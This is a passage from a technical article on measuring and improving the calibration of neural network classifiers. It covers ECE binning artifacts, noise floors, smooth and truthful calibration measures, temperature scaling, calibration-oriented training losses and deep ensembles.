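The ECE depends on how predictions are binned. In the 100-prediction example, combining the middle and low bins gives 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 28, or 70%, are right. The combined bin has no gap, so the ECE drops from 0.09 to 0.06, although no prediction has changed. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, because gaps in opposite directions cancel and gaps in the same direction add up. For the same reason, the binned ECE can be too low with unlimited test data. *Information-theoretic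 Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that it converges to a value at most equal to the true calibration error.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of how the number of bins can affect the measured error. There are two equally common inputs, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. A model predicts a probability of label 1 just below 0.5 for the first input and just above 0.5 for the second. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both predictions fall into the middle bin, where the average prediction and the frequency of label 1 are both 0.5, so the error is zero. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the predictions, and the error is almost 0.5. The number of bins can also change which of two real models looks better calibrated.

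Finer bins do not help if the errors that cancel have the same confidence. The earlier network gave 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.98 and was right on 98% of them, but on only 70% of those from patients who had had lung surgery. Its ECE is zero with any choice of bins, because the ECE uses only the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right. To find this problem, the hospital has to measure calibration separately on these patients' scans. Horowitz and Gal (2026) make the same point in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* about individual inputs, where over- and underconfidence can cancel in the average.

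A low ECE can also take almost no effort to achieve. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe a tumour classifier that is right in 70% of the cases it labels malignant and 80% of those it labels benign. If its developers set the confidence to 0.7 for every malignant prediction and 0.8 for every benign one, the calibration scores are good and the accuracy is unchanged, but a doctor can no longer tell a clear malignant case from a doubtful one from the confidence scores.

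### The noise floor

A finite test set causes an error in the opposite direction. Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero, because its accuracy in each bin varies by chance.

Suppose $n$ predictions fall into a bin at confidence $p$, and each is right with probability $p$. The number of right answers behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. It averages $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. In any one test it will be somewhat higher or lower than $np$, and the ECE counts the difference as error in either case. For a normal distribution, which is a good approximation unless the bin is small, the average absolute difference from the mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations. Adding up the bins and dividing by the number of predictions gives

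$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{m} \sqrt{\frac{2\, n_m\, p_m (1-p_m)}{\pi}}.$$

A perfectly calibrated network that made 60 predictions at confidence 0.95, 30 at 0.75 and 10 at 0.55 would have an ECE of 0.045 on average, half of the 0.09 in the example.

Test sets are usually much larger, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images. The next table gives the floor for two calibrated networks, one about 95% accurate and the other about 78%, with 15 equal-width bins. The confidence distributions are assumptions chosen to give these accuracies, with most predictions near 1 and a long tail below. Each "term" is one square root from the formula.

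| Average confidence in bin | Predictions, 95% network | Term | Predictions, 78% network | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.985 | 8,400 | 8.9 | 4,500 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 5.4 | 700 | 6.3 |
| 0.83 | 300 | 5.2 | 600 | 7.3 |
| 0.77 | 200 | 4.7 | 500 | 7.5 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 4.5 | 500 | 8.2 |
| 0.63 | 150 | 4.7 | 550 | 9.0 |
| 0.57 | 150 | 4.8 | 600 | 9.7 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 4.0 | 600 | 9.8 |
| 0.43 | 50 | 2.8 | 550 | 9.3 |
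| 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 8.2 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 6.8 |
| 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 3.4 |
| Sum | 10,000 | 45.0 | 10,000 | 92.0 |

Dividing by 10,000 gives an expected ECE of 0.45% for the more accurate network and 0.92% for the other. Other plausible spreads give similar values, so roughly 0.5% and 0.9% are useful reference points. The ECE values reported for mutual learning also have to be compared with this floor.

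The ECE also varies around the floor from one test set to another. By the same approximation, its standard deviation is about 0.12 percentage points for the 95%-accurate network and 0.21 for the 78%-accurate one. Two 78%-accurate networks with ECEs of 0.7% and 1.1% may therefore both be perfectly calibrated.

The floor falls only with the square root of the number of test images. A hospital with 400 test scans would have a floor five times as high, or about 2.3% and 4.6% for networks like these. Using more bins also raises the floor, so a researcher who adds bins to prevent cancellation makes the measurement noisier.

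Chance adds less to a reported ECE as the real calibration error grows, so subtracting the floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, does not work. Take 500 predictions at confidence 0.70. If the true accuracy is 0.70, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.016. If the true accuracy is 0.65, chance raises the gap in some samples and lowers it in others, so the average stays very close to the real gap of 0.05. An improvement in ECE from 10% to 3% on 10,000 images is therefore real, but one from 1.0% to 0.7% may not be.

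Roelofs and colleagues demonstrated the effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They drew 200 predictions at a time and computed the error with 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was consistently well above zero. They used squared gaps, so their values are not directly comparable with the floor above. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) reports the same pattern in simulated models, with the largest bias for the best calibrated ones, and concludes that measured improvements in calibration are unreliable.

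The factor $p(1-p)$ also biases the ECE against less accurate networks. Minderer and colleagues derived the bias for a version of the ECE with squared gaps and found that, for models that are right at least half the time, it falls as accuracy rises. A training method that raises accuracy can therefore lower the measured ECE slightly even if it doesn't improve calibration.

### Estimators that reduce the bias

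One remedy is to estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker proposed such a debiased estimator in 2012. Roelofs and colleagues tested it and proposed another, which chooses the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It assumes that a network's true accuracy rises with its confidence, so it treats any dip as noise.

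Both estimators were less biased than the usual ECE. The debiased one did better for perfectly calibrated models, and the one with a variable number of bins did better for miscalibrated models. Equal-mass bins were more accurate than equal-width bins for every binned estimator. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used each measure to pick the best of three methods for correcting confidences, and compared the picks with those based on their best estimate of the true error. The picks matched for three of the ten classifiers with the usual ECE, and for seven with their estimator.

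The calibration part of a proper score is the amount by which a perfect correction would lower the loss. Berta and colleagues extend this to absolute gaps, like those in the ECE, by letting the scoring rule depend on the prediction. Their estimator, V-ECE, splits the test predictions into five parts, fits a correction on four of them, and measures how much it lowers the loss on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. A binned ECE also amounts to a correction, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the bin's accuracy, but it fits the correction and measures the gap on the same data, so it counts noise as calibration error. On new data, an imperfect correction lowers the loss less than the best one would, so the V-ECE is on average no higher than the true calibration error.

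Comparing estimators requires knowing the true calibration error. Berta and colleagues took the outputs of real classifiers on tabular data, fitted a model of how often each output was right, and drew new labels from that model, so it gives the true probabilities for the new labels. On the two-class problems, most estimators that learn and measure on the same predictions overestimated the absolute-gap error in 69% to 98% of trials. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34% of trials, because of sampling noise.

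With equal-mass bins, however, the ordinary ECE's accuracy on two-class problems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the standard V-ECE. With three or more classes, V-ECE had a clearer lead and was the most accurate of the five estimators for all three kinds of error. But its estimate was typically only about 72% of the true error when that error was the sum of the absolute gaps over all classes. The data were tabular, so the ranking may differ for image classifiers. Berta and colleagues prove that no estimator can be right on average, even in the simplest setting.

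### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

A tiny change in a model's predictions can raise its true calibration error from zero to almost 0.5. For example, suppose there are two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. If the model predicts 0.5 for both, it is perfectly calibrated. If it predicts 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, each prediction is 0.49 away from its label, so the calibration error is 0.49. More data or better estimates wouldn't prevent this jump, because it is in the true error and not in the estimate.

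Błasiok and colleagues therefore propose a different target, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example this distance is at most 0.01, because moving both predictions to 0.5 makes the model perfectly calibrated. They call a measure consistent if it is small whenever the distance is small and large whenever the distance is large, up to fixed powers. Neither the ECE nor its usual binned version is consistent.

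The distance is hard to compute because it depends on the inputs as well as the predictions and labels. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on predictions and labels can determine it at best to within a square. Ignoring constant factors, a value of 0.01 might correspond to a distance anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. They identify three consistent measures that reach this limit or come near it. For researchers who want to keep using bins, they recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result, which makes it an upper bound on the distance. With 15 equal bins this adds 0.067, more than many of the errors researchers would want to measure.

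Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2024, replaces bins with weighted averages. It subtracts each prediction's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so a right answer at 0.9 confidence gives +0.1 and a wrong one gives −0.9. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages these differences, using a bell curve to give closer predictions more weight. Smooth ECE is the average absolute value of these local averages, with more weight where there are more predictions.

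The width of the bell curve has the same role as the bin width, but the method sets it automatically. A wider curve lets more errors cancel, which lowers the measured value, and the method uses the width that equals the value it produces. A badly calibrated model therefore gets more smoothing than a well calibrated one. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the resulting measure is consistent. A small smooth ECE also guarantees that small random changes to the predictions could make the model perfectly calibrated. In one of their examples, the ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smooth ECE is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

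Smooth ECE does not depend on bins, but it shares other limits of the ECE. It is zero for a calibrated model only with unlimited data, and it is also zero for a model that always states the base rate. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smooth reliability diagrams make it difficult to choose between two ways of correcting confidences, because they don't show how well the predictions separate different cases. It recommends plotting this separation beside the calibration curve. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure that is also called smooth ECE, which needs a width chosen by hand and takes much longer to compute on large datasets.

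### Measures that cannot be gamed

Developers might get a lower ECE on a test set if their network doesn't output the true probabilities. The calibrated 78%-accurate network above, which outputs the true probability for every image, has an expected ECE of 0.92%. If it output 0.78 for every image instead, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be uninformative. All the predictions would fall into one bin, where the noise would largely average out, and the formula would give an expected ECE of only 0.33%.

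Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this problem is general. They call a measure truthful if its expected value is lowest when the predictor states the true probabilities. No calibration measure known before theirs was perfectly truthful. Replacing all the predictions with their average never increases the error measured by the ECE, its binned versions, the distance from calibration and others, whatever the outcomes are.

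Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), uses a single boundary $q$, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In each of the two bins, it adds up the differences between predictions $r_t$ and outcomes $y_t$ and squares the sum. It then averages over all possible boundaries:

$$\mathrm{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\, r_t < q} (r_t - y_t)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{t:\, r_t \ge q} (r_t - y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

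Squaring makes the measure truthful. If the true probabilities are $p_t$ and the outcomes are independent, the expected square in a bin with predictions $r_t$ is $\bigl(\sum (r_t - p_t)\bigr)^2 + \sum p_t(1-p_t)$. The first term is zero when the predictions equal the true probabilities. The second term is noise, and moving predictions between the two bins doesn't change its total. The usual binned error with squared gaps also divides each bin's square by the number of predictions in the bin, so its noise depends on how the predictions are binned, and using fewer bins lowers it.

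For 10,000 randomly drawn images, the expected ATB is about 0.000012 for the 78% network that states the true probabilities and 0.000017 for the one that always states 0.78, so the first network now correctly gets the lower value. Both values are small because the ATB is a squared quantity. Hartline and colleagues also show that the ATB is quick to compute and can distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated predictors with about as few examples as any method could.

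They assume all the predictions are made at once. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) deals with forecasts made one after another, such as rain forecasts, where each can take earlier outcomes into account. The truthful forecast is then the probability of the next outcome given everything that came before.

The advantage of the informative network disappears as the test set grows, because the ATB of every calibrated predictor tends to zero. Choosing between models still requires a score that includes refinement. Horowitz and Gal observed that their training method, which makes a network give similar probabilities to similar inputs, can lower the ECE at high settings while making accuracy and NLL worse. They therefore used validation NLL to choose the setting for their method and every method they compared it with, even though this can select a network with a higher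 ECE.

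## Correcting a single network: temperature scaling and training losses

If a network is overconfident throughout, the simplest remedy is to shrink all its logits by the same factor after training. Temperature scaling does this in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled held-out data, which it has not trained on, and record the logits.
3. Find the number $T$, called the temperature, that gives the lowest average NLL on these data when it divides every logit.
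4. In use, divide the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax.

The next table applies several temperatures to an image with logits 4, 1 and 0.

| $T$ | Logits divided by $T$ | Probabilities | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74, 0.16, 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 | 1.08 |

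Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.94 to 0.74. As in the X-ray example, rescaling the logits preserves their order, so the prediction and the accuracy are the same at every temperature. A $T$ above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a $T$ below 1 corrects underconfidence like ConvNeXt's.

The entropy in the last column is $-\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$, the average loss the network would have if its own probabilities were true. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this entropy rises with $T$, and that the rescaled probabilities are the closest to the original ones in KL divergence among all those with the same entropy. They also show that the method works without access to the logits, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the total gives the same result. For $T = 2$, one takes the square root of each probability before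 dividing.

At the best $T$, the average entropy of the network's predictions equals its average loss on the held-out data. For example, the earlier two-class network with a margin of 8 was right on 95% of new images. Its average entropy is 0.003, but its average loss is 0.400. Dividing the margin by $T = 2.72$ reduces it to the best value, 2.94, where the entropy and the loss are both 0.199.

Mattei and Loureiro suggest that minimising cross-entropy a second time helps because a single number fitted on new data is unlikely to overfit the way the network did. They caution that the full explanation may be more complicated for very large models.

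The average NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search can find the minimum. Guo and colleagues report that this takes a fraction of a second. The minimum exists only if the network makes at least one error on the held-out data. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and temperature scaling makes every prediction certain. A network that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no errors on 20 scans, so a hospital with little data could easily have this problem. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1, or adding a mild penalty to the fit.

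Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 fitted the same parameter to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated. Medical researchers still use versions of his test.

### What one number cannot repair

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%. This is not far above the ECE of about 0.9% that a calibrated network of roughly similar accuracy would have by chance alone. Temperature scaling can work this well only if the network's errors in confidence are nearly uniform.

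Suppose half of a hospital's scans come from a new scanner and half from an old one. The network gives every scan a margin of 4, and so a confidence of 0.982. It is right on 98.2% of the new scanner's scans but only 88.1% of the old one's. The fitted $T$ is about 1.5, which lowers every confidence to 0.93. The ECE is now zero, but the confidence is 5 points too high for the old scanner and 5 points too low for the new one, whose confidence was correct before. Under the hospital's 0.98 rule, every scan now goes to a radiologist, including those from the new scanner, which the hospital could have accepted. The same problem arises if a network is overconfident about one disease and underconfident about another, or if the scans in use differ from those used to fit $T$.

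Choosing $T$ by a different criterion has little effect on ECE. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) chose the $T$ at which average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data. Across eight pairs of network and dataset, this gave temperatures of 1.16 to 2.28, compared with 1.07 to 2.14 for the usual method, and similar ECEs. One CIFAR-100 network still had an ECE of 4.4% after their correction. It classified 77.5% of the 5,000 test images correctly, so chance would account for only about 1.3 percentage points of that ECE. Because its average confidence already matched its accuracy on the held-out images, the rest probably comes from overconfidence at some confidence levels and underconfidence at others. Changing $T$ would reduce one but increase the other.

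Temperature scaling also does little for refinement. With two classes, it preserves the order of the confidences across images, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can change slightly. For instance, the probabilities (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) start with a higher confidence than (0.51, 0.489, 0.001), but at $T = 2$ the confidences become 0.45 and 0.49, respectively.

### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

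A correction with more parameters can treat classes differently. Matrix scaling replaces the logit vector $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ minimise NLL on the held-out data. Vector scaling restricts $\mathbf{W}$ to its diagonal, so each class has its own factor and offset. Both can change the predicted class. For example, with zero offsets, factors of 0.5 and 1 turn logits of 2 and 1.8 into 1 and 1.8, so the prediction changes from the first class to the second. Mattei and Loureiro show that among linear corrections of this kind, only temperature scaling always preserves the predictions.

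Guo and colleagues compared the three methods. The following table gives some of the ECEs they reported, including those for a small text classifier on 20 News, a set of news articles in 20 categories.

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
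| DenseNet, ImageNet | 6.28% | 1.99% | 2.24% | no convergence |
| Text classifier, 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.1% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. Matrix scaling overfitted and made calibration worse. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it amounted to temperature scaling. This suggests that differences between classes were a minor part of the miscalibration in these networks, though they could matter more in a hospital where one disease is rare.

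Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies a linear correction to the log probabilities and adds a penalty against overfitting. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later studies found that matrix scaling can compete with temperature scaling if researchers regularise it carefully. Other methods use a small network to choose a different temperature for each input. This could solve the problem of the two scanners if the held-out data include enough scans from both.

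### Losses that restrain confidence during training

Developers can also prevent overconfidence by changing the training loss. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $s_k - y_k$, where $s_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the correct class, the gradient is $s_k - 1$, which is negative whenever $s_k$ is below 1, so training keeps raising that logit.

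**Label smoothing** changes the target by giving the correct class $1 - \varepsilon$ and spreading the remaining $\varepsilon$ evenly over all $K$ classes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient for the correct class's logit becomes $s - 0.91$, so training lowers that logit if $s$ exceeds 0.91. Its margin over the other logits settles at $\ln 91 \approx 4.5$. But the target is the same for a clear image and a blurred one, so it gives the network no information about which images are harder.

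**An entropy penalty** subtracts $\lambda$ times the entropy from the loss, which favours less confident predictions. With two classes, margin $m$ and confidence $s$, the penalty balances the cross-entropy where $ms = 1/\lambda$. The balance is at a margin of about 2.2 (confidence 0.90) for $\lambda = 0.5$, but at about 10 (confidence 0.99995) for $\lambda = 0.1$, so a small penalty hardly limits confidence.

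**Focal loss** multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - s)^{\gamma} \ln s.$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the gradient on the correct class's logit is 113% of the cross-entropy gradient at $s = 0.2$, 38% at $s = 0.5$ and 0.4% at $s = 0.9$. The gradient never changes sign, so the margin can still grow, but much more slowly.

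**MMCE** (maximum mean calibration error) adds a calibration penalty to the usual loss. For each prediction $i$ in a training batch, let $c_i$ be its confidence and let $a_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared penalty is

$$\mathrm{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} (c_i - a_i)(c_j - a_j)\, \kappa(c_i, c_j),$$

where the weight $\kappa$ is larger for predictions with similar confidence. Like smooth ECE, it compares neighbouring predictions without using bins, and it has a gradient that training can follow.

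**MDCA** (multi-class difference in confidence and accuracy) compares the average probability the network assigns to each class over a batch with the share of the batch that belongs to that class. The penalty is the absolute difference between the two, averaged over all classes.

MMCE and MDCA can do little about overconfidence that appears only on new data. If a network classifies every training example correctly, both penalties are zero when it is certain of every answer, and cross-entropy pushes it toward that same certainty. The evidence is mixed. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), MMCE lowered the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 only from 13.59% to 12.72%. Ni and colleagues report a drop from 14.36% to 6.00% with the same architecture and dataset, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

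Label smoothing and focal loss have a different problem. Horowitz and Gal point out that neither is a proper scoring rule, so even unlimited data would not lead the network to the true probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and one of them is correct for 90% of images of a certain kind. Cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.90 for that class, label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at 0.86, and focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ at about 0.65. These losses can improve calibration when their bias towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence from overfitting. But the two errors may differ in size, and if a network overfits little, the bias can make its probabilities worse.

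### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Temperature scaling shows that improving calibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Some training losses, however, appear to lower accuracy, as in Luo and colleagues' results for the 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 77.81% | 13.59% | 2.93% |
| MMCE | 77.56% | 12.72% | 2.83% |
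| Entropy penalty | 76.20% | 12.29% | 2.08% |
| Label smoothing | 76.45% | 6.73% | 4.23% |
| Focal loss | 76.41% | 2.83% | 1.66% |
| Mixup | 78.47% | 8.68% | 2.14% |

Focal loss cuts the ECE by almost 11 points before temperature scaling but by only 1.3 points after it, and it lowers accuracy by 1.4 points in both cases. Luo and colleagues also tested a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Focal loss was 1.4 points less accurate than cross-entropy there, and after temperature scaling the two ECEs were almost equal, at 2.58% and 2.63%.

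In Luo and colleagues' experiments, focal loss had lower accuracy than cross-entropy in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. Label smoothing had lower accuracy than cross-entropy in five of the six, and MMCE had higher accuracy in four. Luo and colleagues give no error bars and took some of the results from an earlier paper. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for focal loss's consistently lower accuracy, although the size of the gap varies between studies. In Ni and colleagues' averages over four architectures, the accuracies of label smoothing, focal loss and MMCE were within about 0.1 points of one another on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, focal loss was again about 2 points or more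 below the other two.

In the table, mixup had higher accuracy than cross-entropy and a lower ECE after temperature scaling. Label smoothing did worse on both, and its remaining calibration error may be larger than its ECE. On CIFAR-10, its temperature-scaled ECE was 1.58% with equal-width bins but 3.02% with equal-mass bins, while cross-entropy had about 1% with either. The equal-width figure is probably lower because errors of opposite sign cancel in the wide top bin.

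Comparing methods by NLL after temperature scaling is more informative, because NLL includes refinement. Horowitz and Gal made this comparison by fitting a temperature for every network they trained. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the spread in ECE between the methods from between 2.2 and 6.3 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset, to between 0.5 and 1.1. They conclude that a single temperature can recover much of the benefit of losses that lower confidence directly. The next table shows their NLLs for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and for a small network on Covertype, a tabular dataset about forests.

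| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, scaled | Covertype | Covertype, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.879 | 0.807 | 0.252 | 0.248 |
| Label smoothing | 0.839 | 0.837 | 0.277 | 0.259 |
| Focal loss | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.365 | 0.293 |
| MMCE | 0.884 | 0.831 | 0.251 | 0.246 |
| MDCA | 0.879 | 0.814 | 0.253 | 0.249 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing did better than cross-entropy before temperature scaling but worse after it. Its initial advantage came from lowering confidence, which temperature scaling also did for the cross-entropy network. Focal loss still did better than cross-entropy after scaling, by several times the variation between training runs. With a 50-layer ResNet instead of the wide one, that advantage shrank to 0.004, well within the variation. On Covertype, focal loss did much worse than cross-entropy even after scaling. The small effect of temperature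 scaling on that dataset shows that the cross-entropy network was only slightly overconfident. Focal loss's bias toward lower confidence therefore had little to correct.

Better training data can improve accuracy and calibration together. Luo and colleagues used an image generator to create pictures that lie between two classes, and labelled each with an estimated share of each class. Training on these pictures as well as the originals raised the 50-layer ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 78.84% and lowered its ECE to 1.29% without any temperature scaling. When they instead added generated pictures of single classes with ordinary labels, accuracy was 79.24% but the ECE was 10.84%. The mixed labels therefore seem to improve calibration, while additional pictures of either kind raise accuracy. The extra data matter for a fair comparison, because when they limited the total training data per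 epoch on CIFAR-10, their method's accuracy was 95.02%, slightly below the 95.38% of ordinary cross-entropy.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

The Brier score is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss, so both can fall when the total falls. When the total is fixed, calibration loss can fall only if refinement loss rises. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken this trade-off for a general conflict between the two. They therefore train in two stages, first for refinement and then for calibration.

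In the first stage, they train all the layers before the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representations of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In the second, they freeze these layers and train a linear classifier on top, using an ordinary loss or one designed for calibration. On CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy in the second stage, accuracy rose from 73.89% to 76.11% and the ECE fell from 5.95% to 5.20%. Their measure of refinement, which reflects how well the network separates the classes, barely changed, from 98.34% to 98.36%.

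The gain in accuracy may partly reflect longer training, since the first stage alone takes 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-100, the two-stage scheme lowered the ECE for eight of the ten methods it was combined with, but with mixup the ECE rose from 5.49% to 27.02%. The comparison with temperature scaling is also doubtful, because the temperature-scaled cross-entropy network has an ECE of 8.00%, higher than without scaling, and a properly fitted temperature should rarely make calibration so much worse.

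Ni and colleagues train the network as usual in the first stage and change only the second. Their full method builds on the experiment described earlier, in which they retrained the last layer with some of its weights switched off at random. It replaces that layer with two small new ones, trains them for 40 more epochs, and adjusts the share of active weights according to the gap between average confidence and a scaled-down training accuracy. This adds about 5% to the training time of a 50-layer ResNet. When they combined the method with focal loss on CIFAR-100, the average ECE over four architectures fell from 5.26% to 1.70%, and accuracy rose from 77.44% to 77.67%.

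Ni and colleagues used one random seed and did not compare their method with temperature scaling. Starting from cross-entropy, their method gave the 50-layer ResNet an ECE of 2.90% on CIFAR-100. Luo and colleagues reached 2.93% for the same architecture and dataset by temperature scaling alone. The training setups differ, but these figures give no reason to expect the extra stage to calibrate better than temperature scaling.

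Horowitz and Gal provide the stronger evidence that training can add something to temperature scaling. Their method, NeSCal, adds a training penalty that encourages the network to give similar probabilities to inputs with similar internal representations. They show that averaging two neighbouring predictions can reduce errors that differ between them but not overconfidence that they share, which a temperature can remove afterwards. Once every method had its own fitted temperature, NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven of their settings, and the lowest of all the training methods in seven of the eight that used images or tables. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer ResNet, its NLL was 6.0% below that of the best alternative. Accuracy rose in nine of the eleven settings, and the penalty added less than 1% to training time on the CIFAR datasets. The gains were much smaller on text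 and tabular data, at most 1.3% of the NLL before scaling. Horowitz and Gal suggest this may be because those networks had less scope to adapt their features.

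## Averaging several networks, and why their disagreement matters

Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do, and tends to lower confidence. The standard method is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. A developer trains several networks, called members, on the same data, runs all of them on each new input and averages their output probabilities.

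The members of an ensemble usually share one architecture. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, explain that the members differ mainly because each starts from different random weights, and to a lesser extent because each receives the training examples in a different order. Training and running an ensemble of $M$ networks takes roughly $M$ times as much computation as training and running one.

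### Averaging lowers confidence

Suppose one network gives two classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.2, 0.8). The average is (0.55, 0.45). The members' confidences, 0.9 and 0.8, average 0.85, but the ensemble's confidence is only 0.55. In general, if $s_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k s_k^{(m)}.$$

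The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' average confidence. The inequality holds because each member's probability for the ensemble's class is at most its probability for its own top class. The two sides are equal only if every member's top class is the ensemble's class. If the second network had output (0.8, 0.2), the average would be (0.85, 0.15), with no loss of confidence. Averaging therefore lowers confidence only on inputs where the members predict different classes, which tend to be the harder ones.

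Averaging helps when the members are overconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained eight text classifiers on news articles without weight decay. The individual networks averaged an error rate of 12.1% and an ECE of 10.3%, while the ensemble had an error rate of 7.8% and an ECE of 2.9%.

Averaging affects calibrated networks differently. Suppose three networks choose between two classes, always with confidence 0.8, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which is optimistic because real networks share many errors.

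| Members' predictions | Share of images | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| All images | 100% | 0.70 | 89.6% |

Averaging raised accuracy from 80% to 89.6% and lowered average confidence from 0.80 to 0.70, so three perfectly calibrated networks produced an ensemble with an ECE of 19%. The ensemble's predictions are still more useful, because its confidence separates a group of images with very few errors from a group with many, whereas each network gives every image the same confidence. In the Brier score, the refinement loss falls from 0.160 to 0.085 and the calibration loss rises from 0 to 0.037.

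Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If average confidence equals accuracy for the ensemble and for each member, the ensemble can't be more accurate than its members are on average. An ensemble of calibrated members that is more accurate than their average must therefore be underconfident.

For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, calculate the size of the effect. They take a classifier's average squared error and subtract what the error would be if the classifier's own probabilities were true. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging $K$ classifiers, where $p^{(i)}$ is the probability that classifier $i$ gives to the first class, lowers the difference by

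$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(p^{(i)} - p^{(j)}\right)^2\right].$$

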